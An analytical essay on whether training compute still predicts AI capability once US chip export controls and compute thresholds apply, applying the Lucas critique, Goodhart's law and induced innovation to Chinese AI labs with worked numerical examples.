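# Does computing power still predict AI capability once it is regulated? The Lucas critique, export controls and Chinese AI labs

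## Training compute, AI capability and the rules that restrict them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since about 2010, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and governments have based policy on that pattern. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, expecting that Chinese developers with less compute will build weaker models. The European Union and California impose extra legal duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. All these rules rest on the assumption that compute will still predict capability once they are in force. The Lucas critique, an argument from macroeconomics, gives a reason to doubt this. People change their behaviour in response to a policy, and a relationship measured beforehand may change as a result. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek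 and Moonshot, which train their models under the chip controls, offer the best available test.

### Compute, loss and capability

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP counts the work done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, would take about a thousand of these chips a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

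Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final large run that produces the model. They leave out experiment compute, which is used for earlier trial runs and abandoned ideas, and inference, the computing a finished model needs each time somebody uses it. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so a lab short of chips is short of all three, but a legal threshold on training compute applies only to the final run.

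What more training compute reliably buys is a lower loss. Loss measures a model's error at the task it trains on. For a language model the task is to predict the next fragment of text, and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that in fact came next. A scaling law states that loss falls as a power law in compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and E is the loss that remains however much compute is used. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to a series of training runs of different sizes. OpenAI's 2020 estimate for language models left out E and put α near 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and cutting it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much compute again. The scaling law assumes that the developer enlarges the model and its training data in the right proportion,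 as the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, so a shortage of good data can make its predictions wrong. Each curve also describes only one training recipe, so a lab with a better architecture or cleaner data than its rival has a lower curve.

Training compute predicts a model's loss much better than it predicts the model's capability, meaning its success at concrete tasks such as writing a working program or passing a professional exam. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves about one problem in ten, while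 a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time solves about six in ten, so a smooth improvement in the underlying skill produces a jump in the score. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts this explanation but argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, because a user of a mathematics model, for example, has little use for an answer that is nearly right.

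Work after the main training run further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers fine-tune a model on selected examples, reward it for good answers and teach it to use tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these methods can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, for what was then usually about 1 per cent of the main run's cost. Some labs have since put far more compute into this stage.

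### Algorithmic progress and a common scale of capability

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimated that, for both language models and image classifiers, this progress was equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, if a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, another lab can match it eighteen months later, after two doublings, with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the second lab uses the full 10^25 FLOP, it gets a better model, one that would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods.

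That last number is the second lab's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor (here, four) for the quality of its algorithms and data. Effective compute is convenient because it combines two very different ways of improving a model in a single measure. But it assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one, which may not be true. Researchers also can't measure the efficiency factor directly. They have to infer it by comparing what models can do with what went into them, which requires a measure of capability that covers models of different ages and makers.

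Single benchmarks serve badly for this. An easy test stops telling strong models apart once they all score near 100 per cent, a hard one gives every weak model a zero, and few models have sat all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, and assumes that the expected score is

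1 / (1 + exp(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 0.5, and the expected score approaches 1 as capability rises above difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capability and difficulty values together, so two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' results connect the benchmarks they took, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the useful quantities are differences between models and the dates on which models reach a given score. Those dates give the capability lag, which is the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower's model reaching it. The ECI misses abilities that its benchmarks don't test, and it will somewhat overstate the practical capability of models trained with popular benchmarks in mind.

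### Why regulators chose compute

Training compute is useful to a regulator worried about capability because a developer can work it out before a training run starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model. Compute is also easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer study, and leaving the choice of safeguards to later tests. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

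The case for restricting compute starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are information that can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out four properties that make compute governable. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Hardware is excludable, meaning that a government can keep chips from particular buyers. Compute is also quantifiable. Finally, its supply chain is very concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over one of those firms can therefore affect supply worldwide.

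The same paper lists what could go wrong, including progress in algorithms and hardware, small specialised models with dangerous abilities, and the incentive that controls create for diversion and evasion. Advocates of governing compute saw early that the controlled parties might respond. But in February 2024, sixteen months after the first chip controls, they had no data to show how much the response would matter.

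### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, filed the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips, computers containing them, certain equipment for making semiconductors, and items for supercomputers. The equipment restrictions took effect immediately, the limits on US persons' support for certain Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and the controls on advanced chips on 21 October.

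The rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has a TPP of 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips that both reached a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its flagship H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, which put it outside the rule.

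The Bureau closed that route a year later. The Federal Register published the revised rules, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 25 October 2023, and the chip provisions took effect in mid-November. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the revision dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size, to counter workarounds. The National Law Review explained that a chip was now controlled if it exceeded the limit on either performance or density. Nvidia again designed a chip to comply, the H20. It has a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but faster memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, then relented that summer.

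A larger relaxation came on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so they would normally fail. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, qualifies. The exporter must certify that the sale will delay no American order and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' facilities outside China.

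It did not apply to Chinese companies that rented chips. Since a 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau had held that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips and sell computing time to a Chinese company.

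The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which was published and took effect on 19 November, narrows this loophole. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already sell such a service have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

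Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. That is about 760 H200s. Running without pause in 16-bit arithmetic, they would complete 10^25 FLOP in about five months and 10^26 in more than four years. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent a useful research cluster without triggering the rule, but hardly enough in one place to train a very large model. The status of older rental deals is unsettled, because the rule includes assertions about their legality that Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge.

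### Thresholds in law

Chip controls limit how much computing power a lab can obtain. The other kind of rule sets requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, without limiting the supply.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force; these duties began to apply in August 2025 |
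| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | Duty to notify the government and share safety-test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations, with a cost test | Safety duties for developers | The governor vetoed it |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Licence to export the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
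| California Senate Bill 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Duty to publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |

The United States thus has no federal threshold on training compute in force, though the 10^26 figure remains in state law, including New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025. The American threshold is ten times the European one, but the largest training runs would grow by that much in about twenty months at the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler report.

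The laws also have to define which compute counts. The EU AI Act adds up the compute for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that scaling laws describe only that run, and that fine-tuning is done too often and by too many people to keep re-measuring the total. This position was easier to defend when the stages after the main run used little compute.

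Compute thresholds and chip export controls depend on the link between compute and capability in different ways. A threshold works only if compute indicates capability well enough that the models above the line are the ones regulators should examine. An export control requires a stronger link, because it works only if a lab with restricted compute builds a weaker model than it otherwise would have. Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds are hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, training with less compute generally produces a less capable model. They attribute efficiency gains to gradual improvements in technique rather than deliberate evasion.

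Computing power predicted AI capability fairly well when developers could buy as much compute as they could afford and no government restricted their access to chips. Export controls have since given some developers a strong reason to change their architectures and algorithms. The rules still rest on a relationship that researchers measured mostly before the rules existed, and it is unclear whether that relationship holds for labs that have had to plan around them.

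## The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and induced innovation: three reasons a regulated input can stop predicting

Economic policy in the 1960s rested on a relationship of the same kind. Unemployment tended to be low when wages and prices were rising fast, a pattern that economists call the Phillips curve. The large statistical models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that the pattern came from decisions people had made under the old policy, and that they would decide differently under a new one. He did not dispute the pattern itself, and he praised the models as short-term forecasting tools.

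The Lucas critique applies to reduced-form relationships, which are statistical links between observed quantities that economists estimate without modelling the behaviour that produces them. The Phillips curve is one example. Structural relationships, by contrast, stay the same when policy changes because they reflect technology or basic preferences.

Goodhart's law, from central banking, and the theory of induced innovation, from the study of wages, also explain how a regulated input can lose its predictive power. The three ideas are easy to confuse, but they differ in who adapts and whether the adaptation lasts, so they lead to different forecasts for AI labs that cannot buy the chips they want.

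### Lucas's argument

Before Lucas, economists evaluated policies with models of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is government policy, such as tax rates, and ε(t) is random shocks. The parameters θ describe behaviour, such as the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, put in the values of x under a proposed policy, and calculated what would happen to y. This works only if θ stays the same when the government changes x.

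Lucas argued that economic theory gives no reason to expect this. The numbers in θ summarise people's decision rules, and a sensible decision rule depends on what people expect. Households spend more of a pay rise that they expect to keep than of a one-off bonus, so a spending rate estimated from pay rises will be wrong for a government that starts handing out bonuses. Lucas therefore rewrote the economy as

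x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

where λ is the policy rule and η(t) stands for random departures from it. A change in λ alters what the government does, and it also alters how people behave. The older method misses the change in behaviour.

Lucas's version of the Phillips curve, which has output in place of unemployment, shows how badly the older method can go wrong. Producers work in many separate markets. Each sees the price of their own product at once but has to guess the general price level. When a baker finds that bread is selling for more than expected, perhaps people want more bread, in which case it pays to bake more. Or perhaps all prices have gone up, in which case it doesn't. The baker has only past experience to go on. Let τ² be the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² the variance of the general level around what people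 expected. The baker's best guess attributes a share

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any price surprise to the market for bread. (Lucas reuses the letter θ, which here is a single number.) Adding up all the producers gives

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how much producers expand when they believe that their own price has risen relative to others.

Suppose τ² is 3, σ² is 1 and β is 1, so that θ is 0.75, and suppose people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent. In years when inflation is 4 per cent, output is 1.5 per cent above trend, and in years when it is zero, output is 1.5 per cent below. An economist who plots these years finds that each extra point of inflation reliably goes with 0.75 per cent more output. This relationship implies that inflation of 6 per cent would keep output 3 per cent above trend. If a government tries this, output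 does rise that far at first, because people still expect inflation of 2 per cent. Once they expect 6 per cent, inflation no longer surprises them, and output falls back to trend. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² rises to 9, θ drops to 0.25, and an inflation surprise moves output only a third as much as before.

β and τ², the structural parameters in the example, have not changed. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable because it reflects such things as how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Someone who knew β, τ² and the new policy rule could have predicted the outcome, but Lucas added that this works only if the people affected understand the rule too. If a government changes policy through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people find out only gradually, and nobody can forecast their response.

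How long people expect a policy to last can matter more than its size. Lucas analysed a tax credit for companies that buy equipment, which earlier researchers had treated as if companies thought it permanent. A company that expects the credit to end next year will hurry to buy this year. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, Lucas calculated that introducing a credit companies expect to be short-lived raises the stock of equipment they want about seven times as much as one they expect to be permanent. In a more realistic case, with the credit off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was still about 4.5.

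The paper also explains how a model can forecast well and still be a misleading guide to policy. Forecasters in the 1970s seldom used data from before 1947. They re-estimated their equations often and shifted them up or down after a run of errors. These corrections keep a model up to date as behaviour gradually changes, but they don't show how people would respond to an untried policy.

### How far behaviour shifts

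Lucas concluded that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of an economic model. The size of the effect depends on the policy, and for some it is negligible.

In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) separated two effects of a central bank's actions. The direct effect is what happens while people still believe the bank is following its old policy. The expectations-formation effect is the additional effect if people conclude that the policy has changed. In their model, people cannot observe the policy itself, so they update their beliefs about it using only the growth of the money supply.

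A simple calculation shows why persistence matters so much in a model like this. Suppose people think the odds are 19 to 1 that the old policy is still in force, and each month's figure is twice as likely under a new policy as under the old one. After one month, the odds are 9.5 to 1 in favour of the old policy. After five months, they are 32 to 19 in favour of the new one. This is consistent with Leeper and Zha's finding that a small, persistent intervention is more likely to disrupt a model than a large, brief one.

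They call an intervention modest if its direct effects stay within the normal historical range, with two standard deviations as the threshold for concern. Many of the interest-rate changes that the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this test but still large enough to matter for the economy. Exceeding the threshold is only a warning sign, because an unusually large intervention may not change what people believe.

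Recent work draws a similar line. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers the assumption of unchanged behaviour least plausible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into this problem when they calculated the best path for US interest rates from 2006. To follow it, the Federal Reserve would have had to deliver large surprises for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that the public would have kept being surprised.

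Other critics think Lucas claimed too much. In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue that he treated a real difficulty as an impossibility. They point out that engineers had already developed methods for estimating how a system responds while someone is steering it. In their account, Lucas's exaggeration held back research on stabilisation policy until the 1990s. Keynesian economists also doubted that shifting behaviour explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. The Lucas critique can't establish without evidence whether a given set of parameters has moved, or how far.

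### Chip controls as a change in the policy rule

Few authors apply the Lucas critique to AI compute by name, so whether it carries over still has to be tested. The closest precedent is in financial regulation. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability*, use the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law to explain why the private sector responds to new rules in ways that regulators don't expect. They consider this a minor problem for routine bank supervision, where data are plentiful and events frequent, but a serious one for crisis prevention, because a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis only one year in 43. The chip controls are closer to crisis prevention, because they involve one large policy, a handful of important labs and four years of data.

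In Lucas's notation, y is the capability of a lab's models, x is the chips it can get, and λ is the set of export rules. The parameters θ cover what the lab decides for itself, such as how it divides its chips between experiments and the final training run, or how many engineers it assigns to getting more out of each chip. A lab that can buy more chips whenever it likes may not bother with a month of difficult engineering to save 5 per cent of its compute, but a lab that can't buy more may find the work worthwhile. This change doesn't require any new discovery, because the labs are choosing among methods they already know.

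The effect on the statistics could be large. Suppose that, with methods fixed, ten times the training compute raises a model's score on some scale by 10 points. An unrestricted lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a restricted lab trains one with 10^25, so the old relationship predicts a gap of 10 points. If scarcity leads the restricted lab to get three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 and the gap shrinks to about 5 points. An analyst who draws a line through the two results will conclude that a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 5 points. Yet either lab, keeping its own methods, would still gain 10 points from ten times the compute, so the structural relationship is unchanged even though the reduced-form one has weakened. A government that relied on the old line would overestimate how far the controls hold the restricted lab back, but if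 it switched to the new line it would underestimate how much the lab could gain from more chips.

Expectations should matter here as they did for the tax credit. Nvidia could legally sell its H800 chip to China for roughly a year before the revised rules covered it. A Chinese lab that expected the gap to close had good reason to buy far more chips than it needed at the time. A lab also has much more reason to rewrite its training software to suit scarce chips if it expects the scarcity to last than if it expects relief within months. US policy has made it hard to judge how long the scarcity will last. Washington reversed its position on the H20 within a few months in 2025, and Lucas thought unannounced reversals of this kind would make responses unpredictable.

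The controls as a whole do not look modest by Leeper and Zha's standard. They cut off the best chips, they have lasted four years, and until January 2026 nearly every revision tightened them. Legal thresholds on training compute look more modest. California's duty to publish safety information, for instance, costs little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations. A rule like that could well leave the link between compute and capability mostly unchanged.

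### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to hold down inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country targeted the measure that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure a country had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts this history in *Goodhart's law* (2018), said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His conference paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with Britain's troubled experience with a system of monetary control introduced in 1971.

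Goodhart meant his law as a joke, based on some limited observation and, unlike the Lucas critique, no deeper analysis. He thinks it contains the core of the critique, since the people being controlled have a new incentive to adjust their behaviour. But the law also covers the authorities, because officials who have set a target want to say they met it and may ignore somebody they notice manipulating the figures.

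Goodhart's law differs most clearly from Lucas's argument when the true relationship holds and only the measurement goes wrong. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this case. A statistician uses past data to predict an outcome from some characteristic x and publishes the formula. People who want a high prediction can then report x + a instead of x. A larger manipulation a takes more effort, but it doesn't change the link between the true x and the outcome. Suppose a lender's formula awards 2 points for each unit of x, and manipulation takes a borrower effort worth 2a² points. The borrower does best by setting a at 0.5, which adds one point to the score for half a point's worth of effort. If all borrowers do the same, the lender can restore accurate predictions by subtracting one point from every score. The borrowers then gain nothing, but each still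 has to manipulate to avoid falling behind.

For compute, the equivalent is a lab whose true training compute differs from outsiders' estimates. Labs have an incentive to understate the figure, because they may want to stay under a legal threshold or hide chips they obtained in breach of the controls. If a lab used 10^25 FLOP and outsiders estimate 3 × 10^24, its methods will look more than three times as efficient as they are. This measurement error will make compute seem a worse predictor of capability than it is.

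Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail, and only the adversarial one involves an opponent with different goals. In the regressional case, selecting for high values of the proxy also selects partly for noise. A rule that picks out models with very high training compute will catch some from labs that wasted it. In the extremal case, the proxy moves into a range where nobody has checked its relationship to the thing it stands for. For example, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time.

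Their causal variety is the most awkward for export controls. It arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal, for example because both had a common cause. Rich labs have bought the most chips and hired the best researchers. If some of the historical link between compute and capability came from the researchers, taking away the chips will reduce capability by less than the link implies, because the researchers are still there. This would be true even if the restricted lab didn't change how it worked.

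### Induced innovation

The theory of induced innovation, unlike Lucas's argument and Goodhart's, depends on people inventing things. It goes back to *The Theory of Wages*, in which the British economist John Hicks (1932) argued that when one factor of production becomes more expensive relative to the others, this encourages inventions that use less of it. Expensive labour, for example, encourages labour-saving machines. Hicks called such inventions induced, and those that would have happened anyway autonomous. A review in The Spectator (1933) welcomed the distinction and picked out Hicks's explanation of why high wages take time to cause unemployment, which is that existing equipment lasts for years and employers can replace it with labour-saving equipment only as it wears out. A similar delay seems likely for AI labs, which cannot redesign their training methods immediately and may have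 chips in stock from before the controls.

In a well-known objection from 1960, W. E. G. Salter asked why expensive labour should steer a business's research towards saving labour in particular, when the business wants to cut its total costs and a pound saved on materials is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. The same question applies to AI, because every lab, restricted or not, wants more capability from its chips, and compute is among the largest costs at all of them.

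Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) gave the theory of induced innovation firmer foundations and showed that scarcity can push research either toward or away from making the scarce input more productive. When an input is scarce, what it produces is expensive, so improving its productivity is more profitable. But a scarce input also offers a smaller market for the improvement. For example, a method that saves a tenth of the compute frees 10,000 chips at a lab with 100,000, but only 1,000 at a lab with 10,000.

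Which force wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other. In Acemoglu's basic model, the long-run level of technology that makes input Z more productive, relative to technology that makes input L more productive, is proportional to

(Z/L)^(σ−1)

Suppose Z is chips, L is researchers' labour, and the supply of chips per researcher falls to a quarter of its previous level. If σ is 0.5, chips and labour are poor substitutes, and technology tilts towards chips by a factor of two. If σ is 2, they are good substitutes, and technology tilts away from chips by a factor of four. Scarcity therefore directs research towards the scarce input only when other inputs are poor substitutes for it. This may not hold for AI, because research on algorithms also uses chips for experiments, so a shortage might slow the search for better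 methods as well as redirect it.

Lucas set technological change aside. In a footnote, he accepted that it also makes parameters drift, and suggested that a random walk probably describes the drift well. This treats the drift as independent of policy, which fits Hicks's autonomous inventions reasonably well but not induced inventions, because policy affects which of those appear. Induced inventions can also outlast the shortage that prompted them. A lab that has merely been frugal can stop when chips become plentiful, but a lab that has found a better algorithm can keep using it, and other labs can copy it.

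### Beliefs that change their own evidence

The arguments so far take the policy as given and concern how labs respond to it. But the policy was itself a response to the evidence on compute. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the financier George Soros used the term reflexivity for situations in which people's beliefs about events help to shape those events, which then influence the beliefs. He mostly had financial markets in mind. If investors think a company's prospects are good, its share price rises, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money and so improves its prospects.

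The chip controls have a similar history. According to the historian Chris Miller, cited in the Brookings Institution commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), officials imposed the 2022 controls chiefly because the National Security Council, with scaling laws in mind, had decided that progress in AI would depend on the best chips. Because of those controls, some labs have less compute, and their models are now part of the data researchers use to estimate how much compute contributes to AI capability.

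Chinese labs' success under export controls has also become an argument for loosening them. In February 2026, Brookings argued for looser controls, partly because progress from scaling seemed to have stalled and partly because DeepSeek and Alibaba had built highly capable models while the controls were in place. AI has since advanced much too fast for the claim of a stall to hold.

This makes the data harder to interpret. If Washington tightens controls when Chinese models look strong and relaxes them when they look weak, strong Chinese models and strict controls will tend to occur together. That could look like evidence that controls make Chinese labs better, even though the labs' success would be what led to the controls. Chatelain and Ralf put this reverse causality at the centre of their history, and they insist that researchers can solve the problem. Doing so requires variation in the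 controls that does not depend on how well Chinese labs are doing, and there has been very little of it in four years of policy.

### Different predictions for chips

A single lab might economise, under-report and invent all at once, but the three mechanisms lead to different predictions. The table compares these and adds a baseline in which algorithms improve for reasons unrelated to the controls.

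| Mechanism | Who adapts | True or only measured compute? | Do unrestricted labs show the same efficiency gains? | Does the effect reverse if controls end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas critique | Restricted labs, choosing differently among known methods | True compute falls, and labs use it differently | No, they have less reason to economise | Mostly, once labs believe the change will last |
| Goodhart's law (proxy failure) | Anyone whom a high figure would harm, and sometimes the regulator | Measured compute falls further than true compute | No, and the restricted labs' apparent gains vanish under a correct count | Yes, since the reason to hide compute disappears |
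| Induced innovation | Researchers, who develop new methods | True compute falls, and new methods make up part of the loss | Yes, after a delay, if the methods spread and also work in larger runs | No, although later research may change direction |
| Reflexivity | Governments as well as labs | True compute, through the rules that beliefs produce | No definite prediction | Not fully, because the new data and beliefs remain |
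| Baseline: ordinary algorithmic progress | Nobody, as far as the controls are concerned | True compute falls, with no offsetting response | Yes, at about the same time | There is no effect to reverse |

Induced innovation is hard to distinguish from the baseline because restricted and unrestricted labs end up with similar methods under both, and algorithms were already improving quickly before October 2022. The timing and content of new methods can help tell them apart. Induced methods should appear at restricted labs first. The H800's weakness was its slower links, so a lab that relied on it should also have put unusual effort into reducing traffic between chips. A new method for doing less arithmetic would be much weaker evidence of induced innovation, since every lab has always wanted one.

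Distinguishing the Lucas critique from Goodhart's law requires better measurement. If a restricted lab appears to need a third of its rivals' compute, researchers first need to establish how much it actually used, including any chips it rented abroad or had in stock. Any remaining advantage may reflect real efficiency gains, but it may also reflect distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets a lab skip some of the work without having better algorithms.

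The clearest test would be to lift the controls. The January 2026 decision to consider licences for the H200 looks like a partial trial. In late February, Brookings reported that no chips had yet changed hands under it and that China was attaching its own conditions to imports to maintain its drive for self-reliance. Even a steady flow of H200s might not settle the matter because, on Lucas's reasoning, Chinese labs will go back to using chips freely only if they expect the supply to last, and after four years of reversals they have little reason to expect that.

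## Which parts of the compute-capability relationship should survive regulation

A chip restriction can slow a lab down by leaving it less compute for training models and less for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. How well the old relationship between compute and capability survives depends largely on the second effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a small model that includes both effects. The paper considers a slowdown in compute growth from any cause, and export controls are one possible cause.

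### From compute to capability in two equations

Their measure of capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The first equation is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency factor, so that AC is effective compute. F can have almost any shape.

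The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is experiment compute. The parameter λ sets how much additional experiments speed up research: if λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the experiment compute to progress twice as fast. The parameter β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stands still, A keeps rising, and its growth rate sinks towards zero. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the level that keeps E^λ / A^β constant, which is

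growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth in these formulas means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so a quantity that quadruples every year has a growth rate of ln 4, or 1.39. For capability, the first equation implies

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1 per cent rise in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454. At that value, ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

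The last step is to assume that a lab divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that C and E grow at the same rate. Then

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability. Since the time horizon and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant as well, which requires F to be a power law.

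A regression of capability on compute over time estimates the product γ(1 + λ/β), not γ alone. The product is useful for judging a policy only if λ and β stay the same when the policy changes. It also depends on a strong assumption in the second equation, which has no term for researchers and so treats experiment compute as the only limit on how fast algorithms improve.

### A restriction that halves compute growth

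Suppose a lab's training compute grows fourfold a year while its algorithms improve threefold. The annual log growth rates are 1.39 and 1.10, so log capability rises by 2.48γ a year. An analyst with data only on capability and compute divides 2.48γ by 1.39 and gets a slope of 1.79γ. That is nearly 80 per cent above γ, the effect of compute alone, because it includes the gains from better algorithms.

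Now a government restricts the lab's compute to twofold growth a year, a rate of 0.69. The old regression predicts that capability will grow by 1.79γ × 0.69, or 1.24γ, a year. Its actual growth depends on A.

| Algorithms | Yearly growth of A | Yearly rise in log capability | Doubling time of the time horizon if γ = 0.454 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 3x | 2.48γ | 7 months |
| Slow in proportion to experiment compute | 1.7x | 1.24γ | 15 months |
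| Carry on as before | 3x | 1.79γ | 10 months |
| Speed up because of scarcity | 4x | 2.08γ | 9 months |

(The 1.79γ in the table matches the old slope only by coincidence.)

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the old regression still predicts capability exactly, even though it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. If algorithms keep improving at their previous rate, capability grows 44 per cent faster than the regression predicts, and if scarcity speeds them up, 67 per cent faster. Even then, the lab's capability grows more slowly than it did before the restriction. Its algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year to cancel the effect.

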